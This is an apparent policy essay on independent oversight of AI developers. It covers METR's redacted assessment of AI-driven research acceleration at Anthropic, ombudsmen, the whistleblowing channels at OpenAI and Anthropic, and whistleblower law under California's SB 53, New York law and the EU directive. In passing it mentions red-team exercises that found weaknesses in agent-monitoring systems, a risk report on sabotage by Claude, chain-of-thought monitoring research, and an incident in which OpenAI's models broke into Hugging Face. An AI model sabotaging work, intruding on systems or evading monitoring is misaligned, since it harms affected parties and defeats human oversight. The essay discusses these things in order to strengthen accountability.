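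The point about authority is correct, because a contract can end and no law requires Anthropic to renew it. But the social ties do not seem to have made METR timid. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which partly covered the danger of AI doing AI research, and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. METR also lists two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, that found new weaknesses in the companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. METR does not depend on the companies for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

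METR's publication rights have varied between documents. The participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude and published its opinion of the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each publication, which METR helpfully states at the top.

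### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The fullest test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models help build their successors may soon move faster than anyone can oversee. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

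Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced the newer terms, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

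METR still published much of what it found. It said that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The main conclusion reached the general public the same day through Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) and other coverage.

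Readers lost the means to check that conclusion. The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many test scores. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was modest. METR's staff settled, though not unanimously, on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence they could not show.

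METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) sets side by side in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

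Anthropic did not redact this comparison, although it is more awkward for the company than anything else METR published from the visit. That is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its redactions simply to avoid embarrassment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

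McCandlish's second reason is about safety as well as money, since a published recipe for faster research could speed up every developer. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence fits that description, because Anthropic judged its own claim. The company has faced criticism on this point in a review by one of its own models, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had the model compare a draft risk report with internal messages, documents and code. The review, which Anthropic published, included the objection that the company had cut one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

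Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why an evaluator's verdict is not enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant's signature is useful without the receipts because accountants share detailed rules on what sound accounts look like. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other researchers can't help develop them without seeing the evidence. METR itself said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

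An outside arbiter with no stake in Anthropic could improve on this at little cost by reading the disputed passages, deciding which would help another developer, and publishing how many cuts it upheld and rejected. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by mid-December what governments could do to help embedded evaluators and keep them independent. Such an arbiter would fit well in that proposal.

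### Employees with fewer rights than visitors

METR published those sentences from the private risk report with Anthropic's knowledge and remained welcome, but an employee who published them without permission would have broken a confidentiality agreement. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and a few weeks later it invited four such organisations in. Some outsiders therefore now have publication rights that employees lack. They can publish unwelcome conclusions that management cannot veto, and at Anthropic METR can also say when management has removed evidence.

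Employees have advantages over outside assessors. There are more of them, they see a model from its first day of training, and they hear what colleagues say at lunch. METR came for 11 weeks, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. The best arrangement would use both, with staff doing the long studies and outside assessors checking what the company lets staff publish.

Companies have some real reasons to restrict what their employees publish. Readers and courts treat an employee's paper as a company statement, and a plaintiff's lawyer can quote it as an admission. A company with thousands of staff also can't let each employee decide what is confidential. But neither reason supports a general veto over a safety team's papers. A disclaimer can make clear that a paper gives the researchers' own views, as it does for economists at many central banks. A disclaimer would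 not keep the paper out of court, but a company that knows its product does harm has a weak claim to withhold that knowledge from the people harmed. The right to publish could also cover one or two named teams instead of the whole staff.

Anthropic could give its societal impacts team the publishing terms it announced for METR in October. Under those terms, Anthropic has no veto, can redact only in categories set in advance, and must tell readers wherever it has cut something. It has already accepted the risk of letting outsiders publish on these terms. The change would also help outside reviewers, because they rely partly on what employees tell them. METR learned some of what it knows from 15 or so interviews with employees, and an employee who fears punishment for frankness will tell an interviewer only what the company would say publicly.

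## Ombudsmen and internal complaint channels

A researcher who is not allowed to publish a finding can still complain about how the company handled it. The complaint might be that a manager skipped a test, softened a summary for the board or moved someone off a project for asking awkward questions. Ombudsmen have handled complaints like these for two centuries, mostly without the power to give binding orders. The best-known AI companies rely instead on complaint channels that their own staff run.

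### Two offices with the same name

A parliamentary ombudsman is a public official, in an office established by law, who investigates complaints about government bodies and reports publicly. Sweden created the first in 1809. An organisational ombudsman works inside a company, university or agency, is appointed by its management, and confidentially helps staff with problems at work.

The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, is a parliamentary ombudsman. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, currently Teresa Anjinho, and the EU treaties guarantee her independence, according to the office's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). Most complaints receive only a reply. The *Annual Report 2025* shows that the office opened an inquiry into 480 (13.8%) of the complaints it dealt with that year. Complaints outside its remit rose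 by 62%, apparently in part because people were using AI to write them.

Once an inquiry is open, the office asks the institution for an explanation and can inspect its files. If something seems to have gone wrong, the ombudsman usually proposes a solution that both sides could accept. If that fails, she can find maladministration and make a formal recommendation. Maladministration covers faults such as unfairness, unjustified secrecy and long delays. She ends the case with a published decision, which may add suggestions for the future. In an important case she can also send Parliament a special report. Inquiries closed in 2025 took five months on average, and about one in eight took more than a year.

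An organisational ombudsman's case usually starts with a private conversation. The ombudsman explains the rules, goes through the visitor's options and asks what the visitor wants to happen. With permission, the ombudsman may then raise the matter with an executive without giving a name, or mediate between two people. The profession's international association expects its members to be independent, impartial, informal and confidential. Ombudsmen don't carry out formal investigations or keep records that identify visitors, and telling an ombudsman about a problem does not count as notifying the company. They break confidentiality when someone faces an imminent risk of serious harm.

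A person who visits an ombudsman may get only good advice, but an ombudsman who hears the same complaint from six people can tell the company's leaders about the pattern without identifying any of them. This confidentiality has legal limits in the United States. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege that would have let an aircraft maker keep its ombudsman's conversations out of a dismissed employee's lawsuit.

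### What an acceptance rate measures

The European Ombudsman publishes an acceptance rate, the share of its solutions, recommendations and suggestions that received a positive reply. Institutions have up to six months to respond to suggestions, so the latest figures cover cases that closed in 2024. Institutions accepted 89% of proposed solutions and 78% of suggestions, but only 72% of proposals overall, so they must have accepted fewer than 72% of recommendations. The office's discussion of the rate gives no separate figure for recommendations. Its report on 2019 cases, *Putting it Right?* (2020), had a section on each type of proposal.

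Recommendations are the hardest test, because the ombudsman often makes them after an institution has rejected a milder proposal. For example, the European Commission refused to release a report on whether the social network X was complying with EU digital rules. The ombudsman recommended that it reconsider, but the Commission still withheld the report. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, she expressed regret about this in her final decision and closed the inquiry.

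England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about councils, reports compliance above 99% in most years. Its rate is defined differently, as the share of cases in which the ombudsman was satisfied that a council had carried out the remedy. Councils have usually agreed to that remedy before the final decision, and many remedies are modest, such as an apology, a few hundred pounds or a review of a procedure. The figure is good evidence that councils keep these promises, but it shows little about how they would respond to a demand that cost them millions.

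An ombudsman can raise the share of its recommendations that management accepts by asking for less. Suppose an AI company's ombudsman makes ten recommendations in a year, nine for better record-keeping and one to postpone a launch, and management rejects only the postponement. The acceptance rate is 90%. The next year, the ombudsman could reach 100% by recommending only better record-keeping. A company that publishes its acceptance rate should therefore also publish the recommendations it rejected.

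The rate can also understate an ombudsman's influence. The European Ombudsman conducted a major inquiry into the Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016, but the office could not praise the steps the Commission had taken until 2025. Much of the office's success also comes before any formal finding. Of the 405 inquiries it closed in 2025, 255 ended with the institution settling or at least partly solving the matter, and 17 ended in a finding of maladministration.

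### Why institutions comply

Publicity is part of the explanation. In The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, Anjinho says of the Commission's handling of document requests, "I'll put the issue in the public eye." If nothing improved by the end of the year, she would consider opening an inquiry herself.

Cooperation may matter as much. In 2001, Marc Hertogh, a Dutch legal scholar, compared how administrative courts and the national ombudsman influenced government policy in the Netherlands. He found that the ombudsman had more influence, although only the courts could compel anyone, and he attributed this to the ombudsman's cooperation with officials. His evidence came from case studies, so it can't show how general the effect is.

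A court can also make an ombudsman's findings hard to ignore. In 2006 the British parliamentary ombudsman, Ann Abraham, found that official leaflets had misled workers about the safety of their company pensions, and ministers rejected the finding. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that ministers needed cogent reasons to reject it and that merely preferring their own view was not enough. They could still refuse her recommendations. By then, pressure from members of Parliament and pensioners had led the government to offer more compensation.

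An organisational ombudsman gives up the use of publicity to keep complaints confidential, and has no parliament or court to back its recommendations. It therefore relies on the company's cooperation, which works well when a manager has made a mistake but less well when the company has a large financial reason to continue what it is doing. An AI company could give its ombudsman some leverage by letting it take unresolved concerns to the board's safety committee and publish an annual report.

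### How ombudsman offices end

Even a statute may not keep an ombudsman's office open. When Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it gave the department a civil rights office and an ombudsman for immigration services. Congress added an ombudsman for immigration detention after reports of abuse during the first Trump administration, according to Public Citizen. WOLA's *Denouncing into the Void* describes how, on 21 March 2025, the department notified nearly all staff of the three offices that it was abolishing their jobs. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* quotes the department's explanation that such offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations."

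They probably did slow down operations. An assessor who wants another week of tests does too, and an executive at an AI company could make the same complaint.

Three nonprofit groups sued. On 23 May the department said it would not abolish the offices after all. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices* describes the announcement as short notes at the top of the offices' web pages. The case was before Judge Ana Reyes, who also heard the inspectors general's case. In July the court denied the groups' request for a preliminary injunction as moot, meaning there was no longer anything to stop. In March 2026 it refused to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward, which represents the groups.

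The detention ombudsman's office closed anyway. ABC News (2026) reported in May that a bill to fund the department left out the office, and that the department would not say whether the office would reopen. The lawsuit was still running, and Anthony Enriquez, a lawyer at one of the groups suing, pointed out that Congress had never repealed the law requiring the office. The department had avoided an injunction by posting a note on a website, and a year later detainees had no ombudsman's office to complain to.

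Ombudsmen appointed by management are easier to remove. The New York Times created the post of public editor in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair fabricated stories. The public editor, a journalist, investigated readers' complaints about the newspaper and wrote columns that its editors did not control. The publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., abolished the post in May 2017, about a year after the sixth public editor, Liz Spayd, started. He argued that readers on social media now did the job more vigilantly than one person could. The Washington Post had replaced its ombudsman with a less independent reader representative in 2013.

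Sulzberger was right that the newspaper had many critics, but readers on social media could not walk over to an editor's desk and ask why a story had changed overnight. An AI company could make the same argument, since outside researchers and journalists already examine its models. They can test a released model, but they usually can't find out who decided to skip a test before the release.

### Hotlines at listed companies

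Most large American companies have an internal hotline or website for reporting misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed companies. According to JD Supra, the data came from NAVEX, which runs such systems for its clients.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in staff use of a company's internal reporting system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

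A company with many internal reports need not have more problems than a company with few. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a company with many reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. Some executives nevertheless told compliance officers that their goal was to receive no reports, according to NAVEX's *Research*. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about its hotline.

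The study does not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that were growing fast, had weak governance or showed signs of manipulated profits used their systems less, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Such companies might be sued more often with or without a hotline, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The data also come from one vendor's clients, all of which had chosen to buy a system.

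The results apply only partly to AI safety. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and false accounts, which a trained investigator can usually confirm or dismiss. A claim that a model is more dangerous than management believes may stay in dispute for years and never lead to a lawsuit. AI companies are also growing extremely fast, and in this study rapid growth was associated with less use of the system.

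Soltes (2020) notes in *Paper Versus Practice* that regulators encourage companies to have hotlines. Having one is therefore weak evidence that anybody acts on the calls. AI companies face similar pressure, since California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A channel's usefulness depends on who reads the reports and what that person has to do next.

### OpenAI's two procedures

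OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns that October, a few months after a public row over restrictive exit agreements. Under the version adopted in January 2026, the Compliance team manages the hotline and oversees the review of reports, which follow one of two procedures (OpenAI, 2026).

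OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. It also gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Unless circumstances are unusual, it updates the person who made the report within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

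Under the policy, an "AI Safety Concern" gets a review that "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance asks specialists whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review.

The distinction is reasonable because researchers constantly disagree about risk, and reading the evidence differently from a colleague is not an offence. But the review is meant to establish whether the decision-makers were informed, not whether they were right. If the chief executive read a full and alarming assessment and launched the model anyway, Compliance could properly close the case. The review would be more useful to a researcher who suspects that the alarming part never reached the chief executive.

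The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. A researcher who learns that someone skipped a required test will rarely know whether it was deliberate. Reporting it as possible misconduct would be sensible, because that procedure provides an investigator and a date.

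The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, criticised the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. It still found no appeal process, no way for an unsatisfied employee to go directly to the board's safety committee, no published figures on reports, and little evidence of how independent Compliance is from executives.

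### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was not public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025), but it has since published one. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time, according to AIWI. Anonymous reports go through a system run by NAVEX, the company that supplied Stubben and Welch with their data. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and it published the new version in March (Anthropic, 2026).

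Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in 2026, lets staff choose who receives a report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer, together with the chief executive, may have made the decision being reported. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

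| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, breach of scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | A manager, HR, Legal, Security or Compliance | Compliance, with specialists | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director if it concerns the officer |
| What follows | An investigation | A review of how the decision was made | An investigation with documented findings |
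| Timing | Update within 30 days | No deadline | "Promptly" |
| What the board hears | Its Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | Its safety committee may hear of some cases | Quarterly updates on reports, upheld or not |

Anthropic promises its board more than OpenAI does, but its anonymous channel covers fewer concerns. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that might disempower them. If managers had ignored this finding, they would probably not have breached a policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a general forum where a researcher could raise such a safety concern, but reserves the anonymous channel for breaches. At OpenAI, the same researcher could use the anonymous line, because the company's definition of a safety concern includes harm to customers and society.

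Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could check whether staff who reported breaches got an answer. Neither company promises to publish how many reports it receives or upholds.

### Anonymity in a small team

OpenAI says it has no access to the technical data that could identify an anonymous reporter. This protects a safety researcher much less than someone who reports a common problem, such as false expense claims, in a company of thousands, because the content of a safety researcher's report narrows down who could have written it.

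An anonymous report can still expose its author when few people knew the details. If four people ran a test that a manager later cancelled, someone reading a report about the cancellation has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, or one in two if two of the four were on holiday that week. A vaguer report would hide the author better, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate reports that are too vague.

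The European appendix to OpenAI's policy addresses part of this problem. It forbids the company to disclose information that could identify the reporter without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, the policy says only that information will be shared with the few people who need it. OpenAI could extend the European wording to every employee, but the specialists who review a technical complaint may be the reporter's close colleagues, and they may recognise who wrote it before anyone discloses anything.

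An organisational ombudsman can help protect researchers by waiting until several people have raised a problem and then reporting it as a pattern, though there may not be time for this before a launch. Automatically reporting waived tests to the board would protect researchers better, because nobody would need to complain.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Staff also judge a complaint channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up. OpenAI says its dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was unrelated to raising safety concerns. According to ABC News, the three wrote to the company's oversight bodies that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

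Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds Wang's account that she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Koch co-leads AIWI and is not neutral, and OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information. But if colleagues believe Wang, the next person who sees something by accident has a strong reason not to report it.

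OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure and mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and lists Compliance among the teams that typically investigate misconduct. A researcher may therefore have to bring a safety concern to the same team that could later investigate them for a leak. It is not publicly known which team investigated the three.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees who report anything start inside the company, so they would make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than external reporting. The figure is therefore not a reason in itself to rule out internal channels. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern is still sound, because the company's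 lawyers act for the company.

### What a researcher could use an ombudsman for

It is unclear whether any large AI company has an organisational ombudsman. One would be useful to a safety researcher early in a dispute, before either side has made an accusation. The ombudsman could explain which channel fits a concern or, at the researcher's request, raise a delayed paper with the executive holding it up. The ombudsman could also help two colleagues who no longer speak to each other, which may be the most common problem.

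The ombudsman could not postpone a launch, order the company to release data or reverse a dismissal. A researcher who wants any of those things needs the board's safety committee, a contract or a court. An ombudsman with a duty to investigate and publish would be more powerful, but could promise visitors less confidentiality. A company that wants both confidential help and published investigations should assign them to different people. The independent directors should appoint both people for fixed terms, so that management can't abolish either post as easily as the Times abolished its public editor.

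Someone in Korbak's position might have wanted to ask whether he could send METR a particular document. An ombudsman could have explained the rules and told him whom to ask, but would have kept no record of the conversation. To defend himself later, he would have needed a written answer from someone with authority to give it.

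## Legal protection for researchers who disclose concerns

When complaint channels inside a company fail, a researcher may consider going to a regulator, an outside safety group or a journalist. Under American law, the researcher's protection depends heavily on which they choose. A researcher dismissed for sending a document to the state attorney general may be able to sue, while one dismissed for sending the same document to a nonprofit usually can't. Protection also depends on what the researcher discloses. Most whistleblower laws for private companies cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

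### Exit agreements, a dismissal and an open letter in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The law gave him little help, but OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

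A month earlier, OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* reported at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign, and had later sent directors a memo about the company's weak security. He said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought this looked bad for OpenAI if true and complete, but warned that it was only one side. OpenAI told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns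 had not led to his departure.

In the same month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered illegal acts but not risks that were still unregulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

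Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for offering few details of any recklessness. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily supply it. In a separate letter that summer, U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers.

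### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of the law. They may tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Their employer may not punish them for the disclosure or adopt a policy that prevents such disclosures.

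The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a safety assessor's written warning to a manager may count as a protected disclosure. Since 2024, California courts have presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a disclosure, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

To be protected, a warning has to concern a breach of the law. An assessor might report that a model could help someone build a weapon, but until recently no California statute clearly made it illegal for a company to ignore that danger.

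### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Workplace Law Blog, *Senate Bill 53*, 2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Their "covered employees" can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. They can also report breaches of SB 53.

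The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

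Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls this definition unprecedented and objects that it leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of a company's own staff. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but a California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) also criticises the late changes.

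Legal protection would probably do little for a researcher on a societal impacts team. Someone who complained that managers had ignored the study of disempowering conversations may not be a covered employee, and such conversations would be very unlikely to injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

The right to report breaches of SB 53 is broader than critics suggest. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid making materially false statements about its compliance. If a manager skips a test that the company promised in its framework, the company has probably broken the law, and an employee can report this without estimating how many people might die. SB 53 also preserves the general law, so employees who are not "covered" can report the same breach under section 1102.5.

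A company can narrow this protection by promising less. OpenAI's framework under California law leaves out the duties of its Safety Advisory Group, so an employee who reported that managers had bypassed the group would find it harder to show a breach of the framework.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers and breaches anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its directors and officers, except those accused in a report. The statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), also requires developers to give covered employees clear notice of these rights. They can do this by keeping a notice posted at work or by sending a written one every year for employees to acknowledge.

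OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern, so the monthly update required by the law is an improvement for staff whose concerns are covered. From January 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. The same high standard applies to employers under section 1102.5.

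The rules on injunctions are more unusual. According to the text in Counsel Stack, a California court can grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The judge must consider whether the retaliation will discourage other employees from using their rights. When Judge Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general, by contrast, she looked mainly at what each had personally lost. A California order can't stop a company from dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct, which is the reason companies usually give.

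Luskin points out that SB 53 provides for legal fees but doesn't mention back pay or damages, and that it lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can combine its remedies with those of other laws, which may fill some of the gaps, but she expects long and expensive arguments about it.

The law would also have done little for Kokotajlo in 2024. It forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but he wanted to warn the public.

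*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed.

### New York and Congress

New York has had a broader rule since 2022. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that a practice breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They may report it to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, and punitive damages in the worst cases. The law doesn't require 50 casualties or cover only people who assess catastrophic risks. Its main drawback is that most staff at the largest AI companies work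 outside New York.

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers fraud at listed companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover AI workers. It would protect employees who report illegal acts or a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into arbitration.

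In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. Congress had passed none of these proposals when Sayidali and colleagues described them in August. They considered Grassley's bill the strongest but wanted Congress to close several gaps in it before passing it.

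### The EU

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the EU laws it lists, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reports about AI. Once a person shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had another, justified reason for the harmful action.

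The directive also protects some disclosures to journalists or campaign groups. Someone may go public if the authorities have failed to act within the time limit, usually three months, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an authority seems likely to be colluding with the company.

The directive still protects researchers only when they report a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may well be a breach. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when a safety team does much of its work. The largest American developers also do most of their research in California and London, where the directive does not apply.

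| Recipient | California's general law | SB 53 | New York | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Protected, for breaches of law | Protected, for catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Protected, for breaches of law and dangers to the public | Protected, for breaches of listed EU laws |
| Government | Protected, for breaches of law | Protected, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected, for breaches of listed EU laws |
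| Outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in an emergency or after authorities fail |
| Press | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in an emergency or after authorities fail |

In American courts, whether a disclosure is protected can depend on who receives it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report weaknesses in a company's internal controls to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In 2007 Boeing dismissed two auditors who were responsible for checking its internal controls and had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the auditors had no protection under the Act because it does not cover disclosures to the press.

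### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access, which critics thought too short. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

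Forlini reported that OpenAI, in its first statement, accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures and "breaking the trust essential to our work". Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

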